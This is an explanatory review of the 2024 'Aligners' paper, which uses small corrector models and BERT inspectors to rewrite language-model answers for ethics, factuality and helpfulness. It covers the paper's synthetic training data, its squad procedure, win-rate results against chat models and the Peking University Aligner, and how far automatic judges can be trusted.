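# Aligners: Decoupling LLMs and Alignment, by Lilian Ngweta, Mikhail Yurochkin and co-authors

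## What did the authors propose, and why?

Alignment means making a language model's answers meet stated human expectations, such as being harmless, accurate or helpful. Developers usually do this by training the model itself. In *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proposed leaving the model unchanged and having a second, much smaller language model, called an aligner, rewrite its answers. A small classifier, called the inspector, scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the aligner rewrites only the low-scoring ones.

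The authors trained one aligner for each of three alignment criteria (ethics, factuality and helpfulness). The training data was synthetic, meaning that another language model wrote the examples. An aligner needs only the text of the question and the answer, so in principle the same three can correct any model's answers. Whether alignment can be separated from the model this easily depends partly on what ordinary alignment training does.

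### How developers usually align a model

A base model is trained only to predict text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions like it, since both are plausible continuations. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and avoid harm. Meta's Llama 2, one of the model families in the aligners experiments, has both base and chat versions.

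Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the best-known method for that further training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to help turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to raise the score. The ranking, the reward model and the final adjustment make up reinforcement learning from human feedback,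 or RLHF.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. An organisation with different standards would need different data and another round of training.

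RLHF also made the model worse at some tasks. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks), choosing sensible continuations of a passage (HellaSwag) and translating French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability on tasks that users may also care about.

### The case for a separate corrector

Ngweta and colleagues argue that alignment training is expensive and that developers must repeat it often. Each run changes the parameters of only one model, so the next base model needs its own run. A new criterion requires new data and more training for every model already in use. An aligner, by contrast, needs to be trained only once for each criterion. It would also work for customers who can read a commercial model's answers but cannot change its parameters.

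The argument that aligners save training is stronger across models than across criteria, because one run of standard training can cover several criteria at once. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used a single procedure to train their model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Having a separate aligner for each criterion helps mainly when someone adds a criterion later, or when different users of the same model want different criteria.

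Ngweta and colleagues also expect their method to reduce the alignment tax, because it corrects answers selectively. The base model's parameters never change, and an answer that passes the inspector reaches the user exactly as the model wrote it. The expectation is reasonable, but the tax was already less fixed than their introduction suggests. Ouyang and colleagues had found that they could greatly reduce the losses by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the reinforcement learning, and the contractors liked the resulting answers just as much. The corrector also adds a risk. If the inspector wrongly flags a good answer from a model with 70 billion parameters, a corrector with at most about three billion will rewrite it and could make it worse.

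The authors see data as the main practical obstacle. An aligner learns from a question, a poor answer and a better answer, and nobody has large collections of these for every criterion a user might care about. The authors therefore write a few principles for the criterion in plain English, add some worked examples, and have a larger language model generate the rest. They can then change the criterion by changing the prompt.

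### What earlier correctors needed

The idea of correcting one model's output with a second model existed before 2024. *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022) used a generator to write a draft and a separately trained corrector to improve it. It also used the word "decouples". Ngweta and colleagues call the aligner a "corrector" in the prompts for their synthetic data, and they credit Welleck and colleagues for the term.

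The difference lies in where the training examples come from. Welleck and colleagues sample many outputs for the same prompt and score each with a value function v, which returns a number for quality. Any worse output y and better output y′ can form a pair, and the corrector learns to turn y into y′. The method draws pairs with a probability proportional to

exp(α · [v(y′) − v(y)] + β · s(y, y′)),

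where s measures how similar the two outputs are, and α and β set the weight of each term. The corrector therefore sees mostly large improvements that need only small edits.

All of this depends on having the scorer v. For arithmetic problems, where the model writes a short program, v was 1 if the program printed the right answer and 0 otherwise. For sentences that had to contain certain words, v was the share of those words present. For toxicity, v came from the Perspective API, a service that scores text for offensiveness. The results with these scorers were strong. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts on 52 percent of the test prompts, and adding a corrector reduced this to 2.6 percent with almost no loss of fluency.

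Welleck and colleagues also tested whether a corrector works on a model it did not train with, which is the property that matters most for the aligners proposal. They trained a toxicity corrector on drafts from GPT-2 Large and applied it to the far larger GPT-3, where the toxicity measure fell from 0.182 to 0.025. A small corrector for arithmetic programs raised the score of an instruction-following GPT-3 from 36.8 to 45.0 percent on a set of grade-school problems. The second result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the corrector saw only drafts that the experimenters knew to be wrong, as if an inspector had selected them without error.

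So the evidence that a small corrector can work with a bigger, unfamiliar model predates the aligners paper. Ngweta and colleagues object to Welleck and colleagues' reliance on a scorer. Nobody has a reliable automatic measure of whether an answer is caring, fair or sufficiently detailed, and they argue that one would be hard to get for most alignment criteria. Their synthetic data lets them train the aligner without a scorer. It also gives them a scorer, the inspector, which is a model that rates an answer's quality with a number. They use that number to decide when to rewrite an answer, whereas Welleck and colleagues used theirs to choose training pairs.

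Another approach, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), requires no training. A single large model writes a draft, criticises it, and uses the criticism to rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Each round takes two calls, so a single answer can take nine, including the first draft. The prompts also grow longer because they include earlier drafts and comments. Madaan and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 across seven tasks and report an average gain of about 20 percentage points. For dialogue, GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4 to 74.6.

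On mathematics, the same loop barely helped, raising GPT-4's score from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. The difficulty was finding the mistakes. In 94 percent of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. This is some support for using a separate component to detect errors, as the aligners pipeline does, though an inspector trained on synthetic examples is much less reliable than an answer key.

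Ngweta and colleagues object that Self-Refine, the method of Madaan and colleagues, is expensive to run because it needs repeated calls to a state-of-the-art commercial model for every answer. An aligner is a small model that runs once, and only on flagged answers. This argument was stronger in early 2024 than it is now. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Self-Refine among the techniques of test-time scaling, which means using more computation at the time of answering to get better answers. Developers who already do this will mind the extra calls less. The aligner keeps its advantage where answers must be cheap or fast.

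Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University introduced another corrector at almost the same time, a single seven-billion-parameter model trained on data from people and from GPT-4. Ngweta and colleagues treat it as concurrent work and compare their own aligners with it.

### The authors and their earlier work

Lilian Ngweta, the first author, was a doctoral student in computer science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Her adviser, according to her website, was co-author Alex Gittens. Mayank Agarwal worked at IBM Research, and Subha Maity and Yuekai Sun at the University of Michigan. The US National Science Foundation funded the work, as did IBM through a joint research programme with Rensselaer.

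Mikhail Yurochkin, the last author, was then at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, where he managed a group working on statistical methods for language models. According to his homepage, he is now a staff scientist in Silicon Valley at IFM, the foundation-model institute of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). He leads its work on data mixing for pre-training, which means choosing the blend of text that a base model learns from.

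Ngweta made the aligners a chapter of her doctoral thesis, *Efficient post-processing techniques for foundation models* (Ngweta, 2025), which collects three projects that improve what a large model does without modifying its parameters. She works this way because fine-tuning is expensive and can damage a model, for instance by making its responses less varied. She also acknowledges that post-processing a language model's outputs adds overhead, and she counts avoiding it as an advantage of her third project, a way of writing prompts so that small changes in format matter less.

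The chapter before the one on aligners deals with images and grew out of *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations* (Ngweta, Maity and colleagues, 2023), which has five of the six aligners authors (all but Agarwal). An image model turns a picture into a list of numbers that mix content, such as the object shown, with style, such as the colour scheme. The authors assumed that this mixing is linear. They made restyled copies of each picture, looked at which combinations of numbers changed and which did not, and used this to compute a matrix that separates content from style, without changing the image model. Discarding the style part made classifiers built on the model more robust when styles shifted between training and use. The aligners paper uses the same vocabulary in its theory, where a language model's output consists of content plus a set of adjustable styles.

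A still earlier paper looks like an ancestor too, although this is an interpretation: the aligners paper does not cite it. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, with Sun among the co-authors, wanted to correct unfair decisions by a model already in use. Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. In their example a model shows an advertisement for a Python programming job to Charlie and Dave but not to Alice, who has the same qualifications as Charlie. Their method sees only the model's outputs ŷ and a table of weights W that records how similar each pair of people is. It looks for new outputs f that minimise

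‖f − ŷ‖² + (λ/2) · Σ W_ij (f_i − f_j)².

The first term keeps the new outputs close to the old ones. The second penalises treating similar people differently, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Alice now gets the advertisement without anyone retraining the model.

Petersen and colleagues argued for working on outputs for nearly the same reasons that appear in the 2024 paper: retraining is expensive, many practitioners lack the computing power for it, and a correction applied afterwards suits models in production. They also considered training additional models to correct the first one, and mentioned earlier work that used a trained bias detector, but judged such methods "challenging to apply to text data". An inspector and an aligner can fairly be described as a detector and a corrector that work on text. Most plausibly, language models had since become good enough both to do the rewriting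 and to produce the examples for learning it. The papers also have a weaker but documented connection, since the 2023 image paper cites Petersen and colleagues as a precedent for post-processing, and the thesis presents the image work and the aligners together.

Ngweta and colleagues posted the first version of the aligners paper on 7 March 2024, for the Tiny Papers track of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. It was a short demonstration with a single ethical aligner. They revised it on 11 March, 16 June and 4 October, expanding it into a full paper with three criteria, inspectors, and a "squad" of several aligners working together under the inspectors' direction. They published the full paper in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, held that year in Miami.

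## How are aligners and inspectors built and used?

Ngweta and colleagues generated all their training data with Falcon-40B, an open base language model with 40 billion parameters. It wrote questions, then a poor answer and a corrected answer to each. The aligners and inspectors learn from the same examples.

### Generating the questions

The authors began with 20 questions of their own, each with a topic and a question type. One asks what to do on seeing an interview panel discriminate against a disabled candidate; its topic is "Disability" and its type is "Questions that require giving advice". Others are simple factual questions about the chemical formula of water or Lady Gaga's birth name.

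Falcon-40B extended this list in two stages. First, it was given a question type, with the original topics as examples, and asked for ten new topics of up to three words. Then it was given types and topics as hints and asked for 20 new one-sentence questions, with its earlier questions added to the prompt as further examples. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 as Topic-Guided Red-Teaming Self-Instruct. Red-teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a model behave badly, so Falcon-40B was prompted for questions that a model "may answer in a discriminatory, rude, or otherwise unfair manner".

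That wording suits the ethical aligner but is an odd way to collect questions about factuality or helpfulness. The paper gives no other version. The authors say changing the question prompts might help for some criteria, though they expect the current ones to work for a fairly broad range. The factual questions among the original 20 probably help.

### Generating the answers

For each criterion, the authors wrote a prompt that opens with two or three principles. An ethical answer should be caring, polite and fair. A factual answer should be accurate and include a request for clarification when the question does not contain enough information. A helpful answer should be useful, positive in tone, and detailed but clear and concise.

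Worked demonstrations follow, five in the ethical and helpful prompts and seven in the factuality prompt. Each contains a question, an answer, a critique and a corrected answer. In one of the shortest, the question is "When is Independence Day celebrated in the United States?" and the answer is "January 1." The critique is that this violates the principle of accuracy, and the corrected answer is "July 4." Every prompt also includes at least one answer that needs no correction. In the ethical prompt, the question is what colour the sky is, and the answer is "Blue." The critique contains no objections, and the corrected answer is again "Blue."

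Falcon-40B is a base model, so it continues the pattern in its prompt. When the authors added a new question x to the end of the prompt, the model filled in an answer y, a critique and a corrected answer y′. Most of the demonstrations start with a bad answer, which encourages the model to start with one too. The authors collected a little over 100,000 triples (x, y, y′) for each criterion. The triples leave out the critique, which is only there to steer Falcon-40B towards a better y′.

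Ngweta and colleagues point out that the same prompt could correct another model's answers directly, but running a 40-billion-parameter model on every answer would be inefficient. An aligner is in effect a more efficient imitation of Falcon-40B with this prompt, so the quality of Falcon-40B's corrections limits what it can learn. The paper describes no step that checks whether y′ is right, or even better than y. This matters most for factuality, where a model that does not know the answer cannot correct itself. The authors acknowledge that good data requires a sufficiently capable generator, and that writing principles for some criteria may require help from policy makers and social scientists. Someone repeating the work today could use a much stronger generator and keep the rest of the method unchanged.

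### Training the two kinds of model

An aligner starts as an ordinary small language model. Training adjusts its parameters to maximise log p(y′ | y, x), the log-probability of the corrected answer given the question and the poor answer. Written out word by word, this is

log p(y′ | y, x) = Σₜ log p(y′ₜ | y′₁, …, y′ₜ₋₁, y, x),

where y′ₜ is the t-th word (strictly, the t-th token, which may be part of a word). This is the usual next-word objective, except that the model has the old answer in front of it while it predicts the new one.

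The authors trained four models for each criterion, making twelve aligners in all. The models were GPT-2 Large (about 0.8 billion parameters), Pythia-1.4B, RedPajama-3B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). Training each aligner took 2,500 steps, or about three passes through the data, on fairly modest hardware, machines with six NVIDIA V100 graphics processors.

The inspector is a version of BERT, a model of about 110 million parameters that classifies text and does not write it. Every triple provides two training examples. The question with the poor answer, (x, y), gets the label 0, and the question with the corrected answer, (x, y′), gets the label 1. Each inspector used 70,000 examples of each kind, most of them for training and the rest for checking. In its standard form, training a classifier on such a pair minimises

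−log(1 − I(x, y)) − log I(x, y′),

where I is the inspector's score. The score is therefore an estimate of how likely an answer is to be a corrected one. Nobody graded answers on a scale, and a score of 0.8 does not mean twice as ethical as 0.4.

The authors released their code on GitHub, and their datasets and one trained aligner on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The aligner, lilianngweta's *ethical-aligner-7B*, is listed there as a Mistral model under a licence that permits reuse with attribution. It has seven billion parameters, more than any aligner tested in the paper. The paper lists no released inspectors and no released aligners for factuality or helpfulness, so anyone who wants the full squad must first train those models on the released data.

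### Running the squad

The squad processes answers in batches:

1. All three inspectors score every answer in the batch.
2. The program averages the scores for each criterion and puts the criteria in order, lowest average first.
3. For the first criterion, any answer that scores below 0.5 goes to the matching aligner, which rewrites it. All three inspectors then score the new version.
4. The program does the same for the second criterion and then the third, using the latest scores each time, and stops.

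In one of the paper's examples, a user has interviewed a perfect candidate who is gay and asks whether to hire them. The original answer begins, "I am a Christian and I do not hire gay people", and concludes with a no. The ethical aligner built on RedPajama-3B rewrites this as "Hiring decisions should be based on qualifications rather than sexual orientation."

Suppose this answer went through the whole squad, in the order helpful, ethical, factuality. The scores here are invented. The original answer gets 0.58 for helpfulness, 0.04 for ethics and 0.66 for factuality. The helpful aligner runs first and leaves the answer unchanged because 0.58 is above the threshold. The ethical aligner then rewrites the answer, and the new scores are 0.41, 0.93 and 0.71. The new answer passes on factuality, so the procedure ends. The user receives an answer that now fails on helpfulness, plausibly because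 it never quite says yes, and the helpful aligner does not run again to correct it.

A later aligner can also undo an earlier one's work. The helpful prompt includes a demonstration in which the model refuses to say whether all Christians are hypocrites, and the corrected answer is that some are. An aligner that has learned to replace refusals in this way could, if applied last, override the ethical aligner's more careful treatment of a subject. A toy simulation elsewhere in the paper can return to earlier criteria. It applies whichever of two aligners has the lower current score, and stops when both scores exceed 0.9 or after five rounds. The tests on real language models used the single pass.

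Because the order is set for the whole batch, the other answers in a batch can change the order in which an answer goes through the aligners, and so change how it comes out. A service that handled one question at a time would avoid this, because each answer's own scores would set the order.

The paper's other examples include both light and heavy rewrites. When asked for the capital of Brazil, the original model answers "Brasilia", and the aligner changes only the spelling, to "Brasília". Another user asks whether Elizabeth, who buys services for an event, can hire her brother's cheap catering company. The original answer is yes. The aligner's version sensibly raises a possible conflict of interest and suggests legal advice, but it also mentions the siblings' "business partnership agreement", which isn't in the question.

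### The running cost

An answer that passes all three inspectors needs three scorings and no rewriting. In the worst case, every aligner has to act, and the squad generates three new answers and makes twelve scorings, three at the start and three after each rewrite. For K criteria, the worst case is K rewrites and K + K² scorings, so ten criteria could need 10 rewrites and 110 scorings. Most of these scorings are avoidable because, after the first round, the procedure uses only the score for the next criterion in line. Five scorings would be enough for three criteria, and 19 for ten.

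BERT is small, so most of the added computation comes from the rewrites. The computation a model needs to write each word is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. If the answers stay the same length, three rewrites by Phi-2 add about 12 percent to the computation needed to write an answer with a 70-billion-parameter model, and about 62 percent with a 13-billion-parameter one. Each aligner must also read the question and the previous answer, which adds more. Three Phi-2 aligners have about eight billion parameters in total, slightly more than the single seven-billion-parameter corrector from Peking University, and a fast service would keep all three in memory.

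Users would probably notice the delay more than the computation. Chat services usually display an answer word by word as the model writes it. Inspectors and aligners both need the complete answer, so users would see nothing until the original model had finished and the inspectors had checked its answer, even if it needed no correction. Any rewrites would then happen one after another, adding to the delay.

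Inspectors are also limited by length, because BERT can read at most 512 tokens, including the question. This hardly mattered in the first version of the paper, where Ngweta and colleagues capped test answers at 256 tokens, but answers of several pages would need a different kind of inspector.

### Weak points in the inspector's training data

The labels have a problem that the paper does not discuss. When Falcon-40B detects no fault in its first answer, y and y′ can be identical, as in the demonstration about the sky. The inspector is then trained on the same text with both labels, 0 and 1. The loss on such a pair, −log(1 − I) − log I, is lowest when I is 0.5, so training pushes the inspector's scores for these good answers towards the threshold for rewriting.

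More generally, a perfectly trained inspector would give an answer u to question x the score

I(x, u) = p₁(u | x) / (p₀(u | x) + p₁(u | x)),

where p₀ is the probability that Falcon-40B writes u as its first answer and p₁ the probability that it writes u as its corrected answer. Suppose a question has one right answer, and Falcon-40B always ends up with it after correction. If it also gets the answer right at the first attempt four times in five, the right answer scores 1/1.8, or 0.56. If it gets it right only one time in ten, the same right answer scores 1/1.1, or 0.91. Correct answers to easy questions would therefore sit just above the threshold, where a small error by the inspector triggers a needless rewrite.

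The factuality prompt makes this worse. In three of its seven demonstrations the critique identifies no error, but two of those three still expand the answer from a bare "Unknown" to a full sentence explaining that the question lacks information. If Falcon-40B copies this pattern, "Unknown" appears often as a first answer and rarely as a corrected one. Even a perfect inspector would then score it below 0.5, although the critique had approved it. The paper also uses a strong repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words already in the text. This probably reduced the number of exact copies and increased the number of pointless rewordings. The inspector could not detect some of those, since this version of BERT ignores capital letters and accents and so cannot distinguish "Brasilia" from "Brasília".

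How much this matters depends on the number of identical pairs, which the paper doesn't report. It also doesn't mention filtering them out. The 70,000 examples per label match the 70 percent of the data set aside for training the first ethical aligners, which suggests that the authors removed nothing after dividing the data, though they could have done so before. Anyone can count the identical pairs in the released datasets. Dropping them from the inspector's data, or labeling both copies 1, would fix the problem. They should stay in the aligner's data, because the aligner needs to learn when to leave an answer alone.

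The inspector is also trained on answers from only one model, Falcon-40B, with its first attempts as bad examples and its revisions as good ones. Any feature that separates the two groups can help the inspector lower its training error, even if it has nothing to do with ethics or accuracy. Length could be one such feature, since the ethical and helpful prompts contain eight demonstrations in which the first answer has a fault, and the corrected answer is longer in all eight. An inspector could do well on such data partly by preferring long answers, and would then too easily pass a long, fluent, harmful answer from another model.

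The answers that aligners and inspectors receive in use differ from the training examples, even when those answers come from Falcon-40B, because the model is no longer prompted with bad examples. Llama 2 makes different mistakes, and a chat model's faults, such as an unnecessary refusal or a confident, well-written error, may look more like Falcon-40B's revised answers than its first ones.

In the first version of their paper, Ngweta and colleagues warned that an ethical aligner could corrupt computer code if an inspector called on it by mistake, and they suggested adding methods to detect unfamiliar inputs. They also tested the ethical inspector on pairs of answers from an outside benchmark. It scored the harmless answer above the harmful one 74 percent of the time, so it had learned something that carries over to other text. But the squad requires an inspector to decide whether a single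 answer should score above or below 0.5, which is harder than picking the better of two answers.

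## How well did the aligners perform?

Automatic judges usually preferred the squad's rewritten answers to a base model's original ones. The advantage over chat models was smaller, and the squad lost to the corrector from Peking University on prompts from an outside benchmark. These results date from 2024 and cover Falcon-40B and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, all released in 2023.

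### The questions and the judges

Ngweta and colleagues tested their aligners on two sets of questions. One consists of 15,000 synthetic questions that Falcon-40B generated in the same way as the training questions. The other comes from BeaverTails-Evaluation, a set of 700 prompts covering 14 categories of harm, from hate speech and privacy violations to self-harm and terrorism. It is part of *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a project built largely on questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. For their main results, Ngweta and colleagues kept only the four categories they considered relevant to their aligners.

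In each comparison, the squad rewrites a base model's answer where the inspectors indicate a need, and a judge chooses between the result and a rival answer. The rival is the base model's original answer, the matching chat model's answer, or the base model's answer corrected by the Peking University Aligner. The three rivals, three base models and four versions of the squad, one for each small model the authors trained, make 36 comparisons for each judge and each set of questions. The win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the squad's answer, so 0.5 is a tie.

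One judge was GPT-4, used through AlpacaEval 2.0, which shows it a question with two answers and prompts it to choose the best one from a human perspective. GPT-4, a paid service, judged a sample of 800 synthetic questions. The other judge, PairRM, is an open model that Dongfu Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on preference data. Both judges give a single overall preference, so a high win rate for the ethical aligner shows that the judge preferred its answers, for whatever reason, and is only indirect evidence that they were more ethical.

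Chance matters more for some of these figures than for others. For a win rate near 0.5 on n questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 · √(0.25 / n).

The margin is 0.008 for 15,000 questions and 0.035 for 800. If the 700 BeaverTails prompts are divided evenly among the 14 categories, each category has 50 and the four chosen categories have 200, which gives a margin of 0.07. An even division is unconfirmed but likely, because the same group divided an earlier test of 140 prompts that way.

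### Results for the squad

The squad built on Phi-2 did best. The table gives its lowest and highest win rates across the three base models.

| Rival answer | GPT-4, BeaverTails | PairRM, BeaverTails | PairRM, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.797–0.811 | 0.755–0.780 | 0.777–0.786 |
| Chat model | 0.663–0.715 | 0.505–0.670 | 0.554–0.661 |
| Base model with Peking University Aligner | 0.354–0.391 | 0.368–0.442 | 0.575–0.649 |

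The result against base models is clear under both judges, but this is the easiest comparison, because a base model often continues a question instead of answering it. These win rates give a rough idea of how often the squad changed an answer, which the paper does not report. An unchanged answer is identical to the one it is compared with, so it should count as about half a win. A win rate of 0.8 against base models therefore requires the squad to have changed at least 60 percent of their answers (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8).

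The chat models are a harder test, but GPT-4 still chose the squad's answers about two-thirds of the time. PairRM chose them less often, and the squad's win rate of 0.505 against Llama-2-70B-Chat is a tie. Llama 2's chat models tend to avoid risky questions, and some of the squad's advantage may come from the helpful aligner learning to replace refusals with answers.

Ngweta and colleagues' claim that the squad "consistently outperforms all the baselines" is nearly right for the synthetic questions but wrong for BeaverTails. On the synthetic questions, only 4 of the 36 win rates fall below 0.5 with GPT-4 as judge, and 9 do with PairRM, though none of those 9 involves the Phi-2 squad. On BeaverTails, all 12 win rates against the Peking University Aligner fall below 0.5 under both judges, and with PairRM the squad also loses three comparisons with Llama-2-70B-Chat.

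The paper also links better results to larger aligners. But Phi-2 beat the slightly larger RedPajama-3B in every PairRM comparison, often by 0.05 or more. The small model's quality seems to matter at least as much as its size, which is encouraging for anyone repeating the work with a newer model.

It is less clear how much the squad gains from having three aligners. On the synthetic questions, the helpful Phi-2 aligner alone had PairRM win rates of 0.780 to 0.796 against base models, at least as high as the full squad's. The full squad did better against chat models, scoring 0.554 against Llama-2-70B-Chat, for example, compared with 0.489 for the helpful aligner alone.

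### The Peking University Aligner

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected answers to about 27,000 questions from a range of open models, including Alpaca, Vicuna and the smaller Llama 2 chat models. GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles, leaving good ones unchanged. People wrote about 27 percent of the corrections. The final training set had about 50,000 examples. In a warm-up stage, the corrector learned only to copy the answer it was given, and then it learned to correct answers. Aligner has no inspector, so the corrector itself has to recognise when an answer needs no change.

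Their headline results use a different scale, which is easy to confuse with a win rate:

ω = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties).

The seven-billion-parameter version scored an average of +23.8 percent for harmlessness across 11 models, on a scale where 0 is a tie. This is equivalent to a win rate of about 0.62 if ties count as half. The paper gives two averages for helpfulness, +68.9 and +21.9 percent. The first covers a test of empathetic conversation and one based on dialogue summaries, and the second covers two sets of harmful prompts. The gains were small where a model was already well aligned. On BeaverTails, Llama-2-70B-Chat improved by 5.2 percent for helpfulness and 2.4 percent for harmlessness.

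Ngweta and colleagues' aligners did worse than the much larger seven-billion-parameter corrector trained by Ji and colleagues at Peking University. Size probably explains only part of the difference. Ji and colleagues also trained a two-billion-parameter corrector, smaller than Phi-2, and its average harmlessness gain on BeaverTails was 19.7 percent, close to the larger version's 21.2 percent. The gap in helpfulness was wider, 17.0 percent against 27.6 percent. The training data is at least as likely a cause. Ji and colleagues used corrections by people and GPT-4 of answers from many models, whereas the squad was trained only on Falcon-40B's corrections of its own answers.

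The Phi-2 squad also did better on questions similar to its training data. With PairRM as the judge, it beat the Peking University Aligner on all three base models on the synthetic questions, which resemble that data, and lost on all three on questions from BeaverTails. The BeaverTails prompts resemble the Peking University Aligner's training data, which drew on a sister dataset from the same group and on the same kind of provocative questions. A fair comparison would need questions that resemble neither system's training data.

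### Where the judges disagree

The two judges differ most on factuality. Each of the four factuality aligners corrected answers from three base models. GPT-4 gave 8 of these 12 combinations a win rate below 0.5, meaning it chose the uncorrected answer more often than not. PairRM gave all 12 a win rate above 0.5, ranging from 0.527 to 0.639.

GPT-4 is the more believable judge here because it contains far more factual knowledge than PairRM and is more likely to detect when a confident rewrite is wrong. The result is also expected, since a small model is unlikely to contain the facts that a much larger one got wrong. Even the stronger rival, the seven-billion-parameter Aligner of Ji and colleagues, lowered the score of the strongest model, GPT-4, by 1.2 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while raising the average across all 11 models by 4.0 percent.

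The choice of judge made a large difference to the results in the first version of the aligners paper, which tested only ethical aligners, on 6,000 synthetic questions. The authors' own inspector gave the three aligners win rates of 0.870 to 0.894, while PairRanker, an outside judge from the same project as PairRM, gave them 0.680 to 0.718. The two judges also ranked different aligners first, RedPajama-3B for the inspector and GPT-2 Large for PairRanker.

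The likely reason is that the aligner and inspector were trained on the same corrected answers, so the inspector scores highly any stylistic habits the aligner picked up from them. PairRanker also did better than the inspector on the outside benchmark of harmless and harmful answers, picking the harmless answer 83 percent of the time. Ngweta and colleagues were right to rely on outside judges in the final version.

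### How well automatic judges stand in for people

A model can raise its AlpacaEval win rate by writing longer answers, as *RainbowPO* (2024) notes. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing the effect of length with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the question, the model and the difference in length. This correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

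The aligners paper does not cite this correction, so its GPT-4 win rates are probably uncorrected. That could matter if the aligners lengthen answers, as their demonstrations do, but the result tables give no answer lengths.

Two of the aligners authors, Yurochkin and Sun, have since complicated this picture. With Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, they modelled the judge's underlying score for an answer as

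Z_judge = β · Z_human + γ · X,

where Z_human is the score people would give and X stands for features such as length or the use of bold text. A negative γ for length means that, of two answers people like equally, the judge gives the longer one a lower score. That is what they found for all six of their main judges, and also for GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge, on two sets of human ratings.

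So GPT-4 may favor long answers, but less strongly than people do, in which case the aligners' win rates would understate human preference. Polo and colleagues think their results conflict with those of Dubois and colleagues because they compared individual answers, while Dubois and colleagues compared whole models. They trust their own approach more because it is more direct. However, their data is observational, and length may be correlated with something else that people value. It therefore remains uncertain which way the aligners tests are biased.

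Polo and colleagues also found that different judges share many of the same biases, so agreement between GPT-4 and PairRM is weaker confirmation than it looks. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) supports this. It compared five judge models with three human raters on questions about culture. On task quality, the most objective of three standards, the judges agreed with people 88 percent as well as people agreed with one another. On the two subjective standards, which are closer to judging whether an answer is caring or fair, this fell to 58 and 66 percent.

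LLM judges can also be unreliable on factual matters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers that language models had written for a Polish legal exam. Its marks for style were close to those of the human examiners, but it missed many of the legal and logical errors they had found. Its scores for the best and worst answers differed by 5 points, while the examiners' scores for GPT-4.1 and the weak model Bielik differed by 29.

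Other evidence is more favourable to judge models. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 of them on 1,994 items and placed 27 in its top tier for agreement with people. The human raters agreed closely with one another (a Cohen's kappa of 0.801, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests the items had fairly clear answers. People are less consistent when judging responses to harmful prompts. In the BeaverTails data, annotators agreed 62 percent of the time on which answer was more helpful and 61 percent on which was more harmless.

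A win rate also doesn't measure how much better an answer is. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) studied a similar case, where a language model tidies up another program's output. The automatic judge and a human rater both nearly always preferred the tidied version, but the judge rated the gap 2.8 times as large as the human did. The exact factor means little because the comparison used only one rater and 20 pairs, but the result suggests caution about reading the squad's high win rates as large improvements.

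This work supports the broad finding that the squad improves on base models, where the margin is wide and both judges agree. It gives less support to the smaller differences, such as those with chat models under PairRM. Ngweta and colleagues report no human ratings, which would help a good deal even in small numbers. Polo and colleagues used between 20 and 320 human-rated examples to bring automatic judges' ratings closer to people's. The Peking University group collected human ratings of its own corrector, and they were mostly within a few points of GPT-4's.

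### Harm categories and the alignment tax

The four BeaverTails categories in the main results suited the aligners. When Ngweta and colleagues compared the squad with a chat model on all 14 categories, the squad's gains were mainly in those its training had covered. This general pattern is more reliable than the result for any single category, because each category has about 50 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 0.14, so a win rate between 0.36 and 0.64 could be a tie.

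This is still a significant limit, because an "ethical" aligner covers only the kinds of question in its synthetic data, while developers have usually trained their chat models against a broad range of harms. The recipe makes it easy to generate questions for the missing categories, but someone has to identify those categories first.

The tests also don't measure the alignment tax, although reducing it was one of the reasons for the proposal. The questions were either general or provocative. None of the tests ran the squad on programming or mathematics to see whether the model's score dropped, and none counted how often the inspectors flagged a good answer. The authors had warned in the first version that an ethical aligner could corrupt code.

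Even modest error rates would noticeably lower a model's score. If a model solves 80 percent of a set of problems, the inspectors wrongly flag a quarter of its correct solutions, and the aligners spoil half of the flagged solutions, the score falls by 10 points, to 70 percent. These rates are invented, as the paper doesn't provide measured ones.

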